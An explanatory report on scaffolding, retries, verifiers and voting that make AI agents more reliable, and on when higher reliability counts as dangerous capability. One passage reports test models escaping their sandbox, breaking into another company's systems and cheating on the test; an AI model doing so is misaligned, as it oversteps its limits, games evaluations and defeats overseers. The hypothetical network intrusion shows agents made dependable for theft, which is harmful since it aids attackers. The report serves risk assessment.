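# When reliability engineering of AI agents counts as a dangerous capability gain

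## What reliability means for an AI agent, and when a capability is called dangerous

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and do research. Agents are erratic, so an agent may complete a task once and fail when given the same task again. Engineers can raise the success rate in many ways, some of which don't change the language model itself.

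Suppose a testing team asks an agent to break into a simulated company network and copy the customer records. The agent succeeds once in thirty runs. Engineers then rework the software around the model so that the agent saves its position after each successful step and returns to that point when a later command fails. In thirty new runs, it succeeds twenty-nine times. The model and the task are unchanged. The question is whether the second agent has a dangerous capability that the first one lacked.

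### The parts of an agent

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent as an AI that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment "with little to no human oversight". The lack of oversight matters here because an agent that needs expert supervision is of little help to a non-expert.

The software the engineers reworked is called the scaffold, or harness. It gives the model its tools and runs the steps the model chooses, and it may add retries and checks. In this report, "reliability engineering" means raising an agent's success rate by changing the scaffold. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the scaffold and the model together.

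An agent's score on coding tests can depend heavily on its scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, collects published scores for GPT-4o that range from 23.2% in one scaffold to 38.8% in another. Those scores come from different reports, so differences in test conditions may explain part of the gap. *Failure as a Process* (2026) compared 21 pairings of model and scaffold directly. Success rates ranged from 19% to 45%, and changing only the scaffold made a substantial difference.

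Changing the scaffold can also lower an agent's success rate. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) moved four models from a minimal scaffold, mini-swe-agent, to three others and tested them on the same 58 chains of coding work. No change of scaffold raised any model's success rate. In five of the twelve comparisons, the rate clearly fell, by as much as 29.3 percentage points. The rise from 1 to 29 in the opening example is deliberately extreme, and adding software would not by itself produce it.

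Many scaffolds contain a verifier, which is anything that accepts or rejects an attempt, such as a test, a proof checker, a running program, a second model or a person. Anthropic finds that checks by code are cheap and repeatable but brittle, while checks by a model are more flexible but less consistent between runs. Human judgement is the standard for both but costs much more. A verifier's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Hacking has many good verifiers. For example, trying to log in with a stolen password shows whether it works.

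Verifiers and second opinions are weakest against correlated errors, mistakes that recur across attempts or models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, warns that agents built on the same underlying model may fail together, but notes that evidence from deployed systems is still limited.

Elicitation is testers' term for the work of getting a model's best performance. It covers the prompts, the tools, the scaffold and the token budget, which is the cap on the text a model may read and write in one attempt. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text.) Weak elicitation produces a misleadingly low score. The risk in the opening example depended on the scaffold that existed at the time, because anyone who wanted those records had to work with it, and their odds were one in thirty. This is true even though it may be fair to say that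 the model could do the task all along and only the poor scaffold held it back.

### Counting successes

The simplest measure, pass@1, is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Researchers adopted it for programming tasks, where a test can identify a working answer among failed ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) explains how to estimate it. Pass^k, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench* for work such as customer service, where a good answer to one customer doesn't help those who got bad answers.

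If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the rest, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent with a 30% success rate has a pass@1 of 30%. Over ten attempts, it fails every time with probability 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, so its pass@10 is about 97.2%. It succeeds every time with probability 0.3^10, or about six in a million. The table compares this agent with the two from the opening example, whose observed success rates are taken as their true rates.

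| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 28.8% | practically 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 97.2% | 0.0006% |
| 29 in 30 | 96.7% | practically 100% | 71.2% |

The column that matters depends on the attacker's position. For someone who can try ten times without penalty and can tell when an attempt has worked, the relevant measure is pass@10, and a 30% agent is already nearly as good as a perfect one. For someone whose first failure sets off an alarm, it is pass@1. The 30% agent is useless for an operation that needs ten separate intrusions to all succeed, because that depends on pass^10.

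Testers have to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. They estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), and average both estimates over all tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* shows that putting the measured success rate straight into the formula for pass@k gives estimates that are consistently too low.

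The average can also mislead. An agent that always solves three tasks out of ten and never solves the other seven has a pass@1 of 30% as well, but its pass@10 and pass^10 are both 30% because repeated attempts don't change its results.

### Two senses of reliability

An agent can be reliable in the sense that it dependably succeeds at whatever task someone sets it, which is close to the usual meaning in engineering. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, ask whether a system performs its intended function dependably, over a stated period and under stated conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to a system working as "intended by the developer or user". That wording doesn't require the user's intentions to be good, so an agent that delivers customer records to a thief in 29 of 30 runs counts as reliable.

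Reliability can also mean that an agent's failures are bounded and predictable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe two imaginary file-managing agents that each complete 80% of their tasks. One fails by putting files in the wrong folder and the other by permanently deleting shared documents, so an office would not treat them as interchangeable.

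Only dependable success makes a harmful task easier to complete. Bounded failure is the goal of accident prevention, and most writing on AI reliability is about accidents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, puts its chapter on reliability under "risks from malfunctions", where harm comes from a system's mistakes, but the harm in the opening example comes from the system doing its whole task correctly.

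Safety engineers have long warned against confusing reliability with safety. Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software in safety-critical systems for nearly 40 years, argued in Communications of the ACM that they are different properties and sometimes conflict. A gun that fires every time is as reliable in a crowded mall as in an empty desert, but it is safe only in the desert. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while polluting the land around it.

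The two senses also have very different standards. Aviation certification, as Rabanser and colleagues recount, aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and no known combination of methods gives AI systems the reliability that critical uses require. An attacker doesn't need that level of reliability, so falling short of it does not by itself show that agents are too unreliable to worry about. An agent that fails one time in thirty would still be very useful to a criminal, even though it is unfit to fly an aircraft.

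A single engineering change can still improve both ordinary reliability and dangerous capability. Rollback, which returns an agent to its last good state, keeps a customer-service agent from leaving a refund half done and an intruding agent from stalling halfway into a network. Pan and colleagues list rollback and validators among the controls against failures in an agent's working loop, and both work regardless of the task's purpose. They also list minimal permissions, independent policy gates and kill switches, which limit what an agent may do and make no attack easier. A criminal who builds a private scaffold can copy the validators without including the policy gates.

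Agents that complete more of their tasks do not always stay within their authorisation more often. Pan and colleagues cite experiments on agents that delegate work to other agents, in which longer chains of delegation led to more breaches of authorisation in some hierarchies even when task completion rose.

### What makes a capability dangerous

A capability is dangerous once it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", according to Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Musheno considers the danger significant if weakening the constraint lets more people cause the harm, or if it substantially increases "the speed, scale, reliability, or concealment" with which they can do so. Under this definition, greater reliability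 can make a model more dangerous even if the model learns no new skill.

The definition ties danger to a particular actor and harm. Musheno describes a gate, the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for an actor, and a ladder of resources the actor uses to reach it. A state already has most of these resources, such as money, staff, equipment and expertise, while a novice has few. AI can supply some of the missing ones, but a model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't provide centrifuges, even if its explanation is correct every time.

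On this view, how much the rework in the opening example helps depends on who is using the agent. A skilled intruder could already get some use out of the first agent by finding where a run went wrong and fixing it by hand, so the second agent saves them work. A novice could not make those repairs, so the low success rate was the obstacle, and the new scaffold removes it. If the obstacle is something else, such as the records being on a machine with no network connection, the jump from 1 to 29 helps neither of them.

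The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform "and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions". By that definition, an agent that goes from succeeding 1 time in 30 to 29 times in 30 has gained capability, though the gain belongs to the model and scaffold together. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability and capability as separate, which is right for their purpose. Their score for consistent outcomes is 0.87 out of 1 for both versions of the agent in the example, because an agent that nearly always fails is as consistent as one that nearly always succeeds. But a victim cares about the success rate, which the score excludes by design. Whether a higher success rate is a gain in dangerous capability depends on the constraint it weakens.

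The actor can be a person or the agent itself. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) separates misuse, where someone exploits an agent for harm, from mistakes and misalignment, where the agent itself takes wrong or unintended actions. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model that follows a criminal's instructions is dangerous without being misaligned. CSIS describes a case of agents acting without authorisation. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking test had escaped their isolated environment, broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

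Reliability engineering affects the two cases differently. A person who misuses an agent chooses the scaffold, can run the agent again after a failure, and can judge the results. An agent that exceeds its instructions works inside a scaffold that somebody else built, usually for honest purposes, and whatever makes it reliable at that honest work may also make it reliable when it exceeds its instructions. Rabanser and colleagues caution that an agent can score well on consistency, robustness and calibration while pursuing goals its user never intended.

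### Risk thresholds and safety cases

A risk threshold is one of the two main instruments that developers and governments use to decide when a capability calls for action. It is a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it in terms of risk, as a quantitative or qualitative limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable risks and triggers specified measures once a system exceeds it.

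Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define a safety case as a report that makes a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for the setting where it will run. One such argument, the inability argument, is that the model cannot do the harmful task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* shows how to make this argument for hacking.

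The opening example raises the questions of whether better reliability changes what an actor can do and whether people applying these instruments would notice. There is reason to doubt that they would. A tester who ran the first version of the agent ten times had a 71% chance of seeing no successes and wrongly concluding that the agent couldn't do the task. The rework then changed the scaffold but not the model. Pan and colleagues argue that a change to a prompt, tool or workflow calls for new tests of whatever it affects, because the old evidence may no longer apply. A rule that requires new tests only when the model is new would not require any for the second agent.

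## What probability theory says about retries, checks and long chains of steps

An agent that completes a long task once in thirty runs can be closer to dependable than it looks, because small chances of error add up over many steps. Suppose a task has 32 steps that must all be done correctly, and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. If errors on different steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability 0.9^32, or about 3.4%.

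That is roughly the 1 in 30 success rate in the opening example. To reach 29 in 30, the agent needs a per-step success rate of 99.9%, so its errors must fall from 1 step in 10 to about 1 in 940. A better model might achieve this, and so might a scaffold that catches most errors before they spread. Real steps differ in difficulty, so multiplying the same success rate across steps gives an approximation, though sometimes a close one. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, used GPT-6 Astra's single-step error rate to forecast 44.8% success on 16-step chains of arithmetic, and the model completed 51 of 100 chains.

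### Checking each step and trying again

The crudest remedy is to start the whole task again after each failure. If each run has a 3.4% chance of success, one good run takes 29 tries on average, or about 930 steps if errors appear only at the end. An agent that can check each step and keep the ones that pass needs an average of 1/0.9 attempts per step, or about 36 for the whole task. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that one full run may get the first part of a problem right and another the second part, yet neither counts as a success. The rework in the opening example removed this waste by letting the agent return to its last good position.

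Those 36 attempts assume a perfect verifier. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts right steps at a rate t = 0.95 and wrong steps at a rate f = 0.05, its false acceptance rate. Out of 1,000 attempts at one step, 900 are right, and the verifier accepts 855 of them. The other 100 are wrong, and it accepts 5. So 855 of the 860 accepted attempts are right, or 99.4%. For any per-step success rate p:

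chance that an accepted step is right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The chain now succeeds with probability (855/860)^32, or about 83%, up from 3.4% in an unchecked run. The verifier accepts 86% of attempts, so the agent makes about 37 attempts (32/0.86) on average, about five more than without checks.

Now let f be 0.5, which might happen when the verifier and the worker make the same mistakes, such as misreading an instruction in the same way. The verifier accepts 855 right attempts and 50 wrong ones, so an accepted step is right 94.5% of the time. The chain takes about 35 attempts and succeeds only 16% of the time. The logs from the two cases would look almost the same, with a few retries and every step eventually passing its check. The number of checks in a scaffold is therefore poor evidence of how reliable the agent has become.

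Before any check, right attempts outnumber wrong ones by 9 to 1. The verifier multiplies those odds by t/f, the rate at which it accepts right attempts divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. With t = 0.95, an f of 0.05 multiplies the odds by 19, to 171 to 1, while an f of 0.5 multiplies them by only 1.9, to about 17 to 1. A verifier that accepts right and wrong attempts at the same rate adds time without improving the odds. To give the 32-step chain a 29 in 30 chance of success with the same t, f has to be below about 0.9%.

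More retries do not help once the verifier is the bottleneck. Liu and colleagues analyse an agent that may try each step at most R times and abandons the task if every attempt fails the check. A larger R makes the agent less likely to run out of attempts but does not change the accuracy of accepted steps. In the example with f = 0.05, an agent allowed one attempt per step succeeds 0.7% of the time, which is worse than having no verifier, because the agent also gives up when the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step. Two attempts raise the success rate to 44%, three raise it to 76%, and five bring it within a fraction of a point of the 83% ceiling. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already argued, for whole programs, that resampling cannot lower a verifier's false acceptance rate, so no amount of computing power can take the agent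 past the limit set by that rate.

The ceiling also depends on what the verifier checks. Suppose the agent runs all 32 steps unchecked and a verifier with the same t and f judges only the finished task. Right runs are now so rare that, even with only 5% of wrong runs accepted, just 40% of accepted runs are right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of getting a right answer within N runs as c(1 − (1 − s)^N), where c is this ceiling and s is the share of runs that the verifier accepts, here about 8%. Ten runs give 23%, and no number of runs gives more than 40%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) adds that an answer which passes only after many failures is more suspect, because the failures suggest that the model seldom gets this problem right.

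An agent doesn't necessarily need to check every step. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much work it takes to check after every m steps and return to the last good position when a check fails. If the verifier is perfect and one check takes as much work as one step, each attempt at a stretch of m steps takes m + 1 units of work and passes with probability 0.9^m. Completing a stretch therefore takes (m + 1)/0.9^m units on average, and the task has 32/m stretches.

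| Steps between checks | Average cost of the whole task, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 71 |
| 2 | 59 |
| 4 | 61 |
| 8 | 84 |
| 32 (only at the end) | 961 |

An agent that can check its progress every eight steps does a little more work than one that checks at every step, and less than a tenth of the work it would do with a single check at the end. A harmful task with a handful of clear intermediate results (a working login, a program that runs) therefore gives the agent most of the benefit of checking at every step.

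### Second checkers and attempts at repair

If one check multiplies the odds that a step is correct by 19, an independent second check multiplies them by 19 again. Requiring both to accept each step would raise the chain's reliability to 99% and take about 39 attempts. But the second check helps this much only if the wrong steps that fool the first checker are no more likely than other wrong steps to fool the second, which is often untrue when language models judge each other's work. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers in one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges.

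With errors like these, a panel can do worse than a single judge. Suppose each judge independently accepts right steps 95% of the time. Every judge rejects 70% of the wrong steps, but the remaining 30% are so plausible that each judge accepts them 80% of the time. A single judge then accepts 24% of wrong steps. A majority vote of three judges accepts 99% of right steps but also 27% of wrong ones, and the chain's success rate drops from 41% to 39%. In general, according to Iyengar, majority voting among judges with unlimited attempts lowers the accuracy of accepted answers when it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

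Many scaffolds try to repair a suspect step instead of discarding it, and a repair can break a step that was right. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026), a company's paper on its own product, points out that any such loop helps only if it fixes more wrong steps than it breaks right ones. In the example, 90% of steps are right to begin with, so there are far more steps to break than to fix. Suppose the loop catches 80% of wrong steps and fixes half of those, which adds 4 percentage points to the per-step success rate. If it also raises a false alarm on 10% of right steps and breaks half of those, it loses 4.5 points. The per-step rate falls to 89.5% and the chain's to 2.9%.

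### Voting when there is nothing to test against

When a step has no outside test, the scaffold can still ask the model the same question several times and accept the first answer to lead by k votes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) analyses this rule using the gambler's ruin problem, in which gamblers play until one runs out of money.

Assume that there are only two competing answers, that each vote is right with probability p, and that votes are independent. Take k = 3 and a vote that the right answer wins by 5 to 2. Any particular sequence of votes with that result has probability p^5 (1 − p)^2. Swap every vote in it, and the wrong answer wins by 5 to 2, with probability p^2 (1 − p)^5. The sequence in which the right answer wins is (p/(1 − p))^3 times as likely as its mirror image. That ratio is the same at 3 to 0 or 10 to 7, because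 the winning margin is always three. Every sequence that ends in a right answer has a mirror image, so the overall odds of a right result are (p/(1 − p))^k, and therefore:

chance that the vote picks the right answer = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each vote is right with probability p = 0.9 and voting stops when one answer leads by k = 3 votes, the odds that the winning answer is right are 9^3, or 729 to 1. Voting raises the odds for a single vote to the power k, while a check multiplies them by a fixed factor. The right answer's expected lead grows by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per vote, so it takes a little under four votes on average to reach a lead of three.

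| Required lead k | Success on the 32-step chain | Average number of votes in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 32 |
| 2 | 68% | 78 |
| 3 | 96% | 120 |
| 4 | 99.5% | 160 |

The lead needed grows slowly with the length of the task. A lead of three votes is enough to raise the chance of completing 32 steps without an error above 90%, and a lead of eight would do the same for a million steps. Meyerson and colleagues used this method with a small model to complete a puzzle of more than a million steps without an error. It mattered that they voted on one move at a time, because votes add up only when the answers match. Two long sequences of actions rarely match in every detail, so the computation needed for voting grows exponentially with the number of steps decided in each vote.

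Voting rests on independence even more heavily than checking does, and an average can hide its failure. Suppose the model gets 31 of the steps right 91.6% of the time and one awkward step right only 40% of the time, always falling for the same wrong answer. Its average is still 90%. With a lead of three, the vote gets the awkward step right just 23% of the time, and the chain succeeds about 22% of the time where the formula with a uniform 90% promised 96%. Raising the required lead makes matters worse, since below 50% the wrong answer is the favourite. (If the wrong votes scatter over many different answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. Two answers is the pessimistic case.)

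### When one success is enough

The calculations so far concern how to raise the success rate. How much a higher rate matters depends on the consequences of failure for the person making the attempt. Let p now be the chance that one attempt at the whole task succeeds, and let d be the chance that somebody notices a failed attempt and ends the effort.

Each attempt has three possible outcomes. It succeeds, with probability p. It fails and ends the effort, with probability (1 − p)d. Or it fails unnoticed, and the person tries again from the same position as before. The unnoticed failures only postpone the result, so what counts is how often success comes before discovery:

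chance of eventual success = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Success per attempt | d = 1 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.01 | d = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 24% | 76% | 100% |
| 30% | 30% | 81% | 98% | 100% |
| 29 in 30 | 96.7% | 99.7% | practically 100% | 100% |

At d = 1 the result is pass@1. When failures go unnoticed and have no consequences, an agent that succeeds 3% of the time will eventually succeed, after about 33 attempts on average. Making it reliable saves its user time and money but lets them do little that they couldn't do before. An intruder guessing the password of a file already copied to their own computer is in this position, while one guessing on a live, closely watched server is much nearer the left of the table. Reliability therefore matters most when failures raise an alarm, can't be undone, or use up something scarce, such as a rare material or a single chance to act.

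The formula assumes that the person can recognise success. A novice who cannot tell a working result from a plausible failure is a poor verifier and may stop at a false success. The formula also treats d as constant, but real defenders may grow more alert with each failure they partly notice, which would further favour the dependable agent.

Detection can also undo much of the benefit of retrying single steps. Suppose the agent in the earlier chain, which gets 90% of steps right first time, has a perfect verifier and unlimited retries, but each failed attempt has a 10% chance of exposing the operation. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.9/0.91, and the chain succeeds 70% of the time instead of always. If the agent got 99% of steps right first time, the chain would succeed 97% of the time. A scaffold that relies on trial and error is therefore a weaker tool against a watchful defender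 than a model that seldom errs, even if the two score the same on a test with no risk of detection.

### Reliability and the length of a task

Testers seldom know how many steps a task has, but they can time a human expert doing it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 80%. If testers knew how the two horizons are related, they could work out from an agent's occasional successes how long a task it can do dependably.

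The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible relation. Suppose that for each minute of human work in the task, the agent runs the same small risk of a fatal error, however far it has already come. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate, and it produces the same decay as radioactivity. It is the 32-step chain again, with minutes in place of steps. If h is the 50% horizon, then:

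success on a task of length T = 0.5^(T/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its eight-hour tasks completes a quarter of its sixteen-hour ones. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon T for another success rate q satisfies 0.5^(T/h) = q, so T/h = ln q / ln 0.5. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.014 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of 2 hours 35 minutes and a 99% horizon of seven minutes. On this model, if horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, 99% success on a given task arrives about six doublings after 50% success. Ord put that at roughly four years, based on the doubling time of seven months that METR had measured by early 2025.

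The model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can fail the whole task, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from their mistakes. He called this evidence suggestive and limited it to one set of mostly software tasks.

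In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts and which allows the risk to change along the way. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is:

success on a task of length T = 0.5^((T/h)^κ)

With κ = 1, this is the half-life model. With κ above 1, the risk of failure per minute rises as the task goes on, and with κ below 1 it falls. The estimated κ was below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows how a κ below 1 changes the predictions for an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours.

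| | Half-life model (κ = 1) | Weibull with κ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 2 h 35 min | 1 h 13 min |
| 99% horizon | 7 min | 25 s |
| Success on a 32-hour task | 6% | 20% |

For the same 50% horizon, the Weibull agent is much less reliable on short tasks but succeeds more often on very long ones. Both differences affect the danger. The gap between an agent that sometimes completes a day's work and one that does so reliably is wider, so reliability engineering can achieve more. Occasional success on tasks far beyond the horizon is also three times as likely in this example, and that is all an undetected attacker needs.

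Neither column is very reliable at the extremes. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the one METR's curve implies. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A hazard curve can also fall because tasks differ in difficulty, even if agents become no less likely to fail as they work. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and the hazard within each task is constant. The average success rate is 73% at one hour and 36% at eight hours, when almost all the successes come from easy tasks. If the hazard were constant across the whole mixture, a 73% success rate at one hour would fall to 8% at eight. Ord raised this possibility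 in a footnote in 2025. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or below could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or even from tasks in which the hazard rises.

Running each task several times can help separate these explanations, because differences in difficulty between tasks make runs of the same task tend to agree. Zhao's main analyses of METR's repeated runs gave no evidence that risk declines within a task, and for several leading models they pointed to a rise. That reading assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than the same work given as a short task. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of arithmetic, where it failed. An open model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of a 24-step task, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. When the last 24 steps were given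 as a new task with the correct starting value, errors fell back to the level of a short task. Splitting up a long task may therefore limit the damage from errors, and may also prevent some of them, provided that something can confirm the value passed from one part to the next.

### What retries cannot fix

The mix of easy and hard tasks also matters for retries. If an agent's success rate on a task is zero, a scaffold that only repeats attempts and selects among them will not help. The scaffold has to supply something new, such as a tool, information or a different way of dividing up the work. It is hard to tell from the agent's results whether its success rate on a task is zero or just small.

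An average success rate hides tasks that a model almost never solves. Iyengar describes a model that solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. Given the model's actual success rate on each problem, ten attempts would solve 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Agents are uneven in the same way. METR reports that one agent always solved about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon, never solved another third, and was erratic only on the rest, where retries help. An agent whose failures vary from run to run is therefore a better candidate for reliability engineering than one with the same average that always fails on the same tasks.

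Attempts can also depend on each other within a single task. An agent that can see its earlier failures may repeat the same idea, or it may learn from the error message and do better than the formulas predict. A failed attempt can also lock an account or crash the program under attack, so that the next attempt starts from a worse position.

Lastly, some steps can't be undone. Suppose this is true of two of the 32 steps, and the agent can retry the other thirty with the verifier from the first example. The chain then succeeds 68% of the time instead of 83%. Even a perfect verifier would raise this only to 81%, because the probability that both irreversible steps succeed is 0.9 × 0.9. Checking the result of such a step comes too late, but the agent can take a vote beforehand on what to do, or rehearse on a copy of the target if it has one. Without a vote or a rehearsal, the step succeeds only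 as often as the model gets it right on the first attempt.

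## Experiments on retries, verifiers and several models checking each other

How much retries and checks help depends mainly on how many wrong answers get past a check and how often attempts fail in the same way. Researchers can learn these rates only by experiment, and they have measured both on coding problems, mathematics and puzzles, where they can score every attempt against a known answer. The most informative experiments keep the model fixed and change only the retries and checks around it.

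### Finding a right answer and picking it out

The simplest such change is to give the model the same problem many times. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) did this up to 10,000 times per problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved, which is pass@k averaged over the problems.

"Large Language Monkeys" tested repeated attempts on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bug reports from open-source software. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined two stronger models, fixed 43%. Each DeepSeek attempt cost $0.0072, so 250 attempts cost $1.80 per bug. Five attempts per bug fixed 29.6% for $10.80 across all 300 bugs, while single attempts by GPT-4o in the same scaffold fixed 24% for $39.

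Coverage kept rising over several orders of magnitude. For most models and tasks it roughly followed the curve

coverage ≈ exp(a·k^b)

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted numbers, both negative. In practice, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 often added about as much as going from 10 to 100. The long climb comes from problems that the model solves only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts.

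Those rare right answers are useful only to someone who can recognise them. On the MATH set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 82.9% of problems in 100 attempts and 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick out the right answers without the answer key, using majority votes, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a combination of the two. Over the same range of attempts, the method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%. A majority vote chooses the most common answer, so it misses a right answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts.

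The result on SWE-bench Lite avoided this problem in a way that is often impossible in real work, because the same unit tests selected the fixes and scored them. A wrong fix that passed therefore counted as a success. For 11.3% of the bugs, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same code, and 250 attempts gave many chances for a lucky pass. Removing those bugs left the results much the same, but it didn't show how many of the accepted fixes were wrong.

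### What imperfect tests let through

Stroebl and colleagues took short programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark and used its original tests as the verifier. They judged the accepted programs with HumanEval+, a much larger set of tests for the same problems. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem. Several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong. For example, one program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

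More attempts could make results worse. If accepting a wrong program did four times as much harm as accepting a right one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if computing was free. This was because the models solved easy problems in the first few attempts, so later passes came mostly from hard problems, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. If the harm was great enough, the best number of attempts was zero. The right ratio of harm to benefit depends on how much a false success would harm the user.

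Iyengar later measured the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that passed the HumanEval tests. Across 17 models, it rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This seems to point the other way from the result of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, which also depends on how many right programs the model writes.

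Suppose a weak model gets 100 of 1,000 programs right and a strong one gets 900 right. At the two false acceptance rates above, the tests accept about 14 of the weak model's 900 wrong programs and 31 of the strong model's 100. Wrong programs make up 12% of the accepted programs for the weak model and only 3% for the strong one, even though the tests miss a larger share of the strong model's mistakes. An engineer who upgrades the model therefore has to measure the verifier's false acceptance rate again.

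Iyengar also shows that a verifier can lower an agent's success rate when the agent has only one attempt. A coding agent fixed 32.5% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked by people, when it submitted its fixes without review. The rate fell to 25.1% when a language model had to approve each fix first. A lenient verifier helped when the agent had two attempts, and a stricter one helped when it had four or more.

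### Splitting a puzzle into a million steps

All these experiments checked finished answers, whereas MAKER, the system Meyerson and colleagues used to complete their million-step puzzle, checks every step. The puzzle was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. When leading models had to write out the whole solution in one go, they usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero beyond that.

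MAKER splits the puzzle into single moves. Each call gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns one move and the new position. The call leaves out all moves before that one, so a long history can't degrade the model's answers. The scaffold accepts a move once it has a three-vote lead, then passes the new position to the next call.

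Before the vote, the scaffold also discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, without trying to repair it. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model tends to ramble once its reasoning has gone wrong. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short answers and around 1 in 10 for those longer than about 700 tokens. Long answers were so rare that dropping them hardly changed the average error rate, but it sharply reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, so discarding served mainly to reduce correlated errors.

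The team chose GPT-4.1 mini because its projected total cost was the lowest among the commercial models, even though others made fewer errors. The run used at least three answers per step, for a total of more than three million calls, and every move was correct. Nearly all the steps needed only a few votes, but one needed 18 rounds for no obvious reason.

The puzzle is unusually well suited to this method. The prompt contained a winning strategy, every step was of the same kind, and the position of the disks provided all the information required for the next call. Because the researchers knew the right move at every position, they could measure the error rate in advance and set the voting margin accordingly. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which means working out what to do, from execution, and they used the puzzle to test only execution. In a preliminary trial on multiplying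 large numbers, they let agents decide how to split the problem, and they call the results promising.

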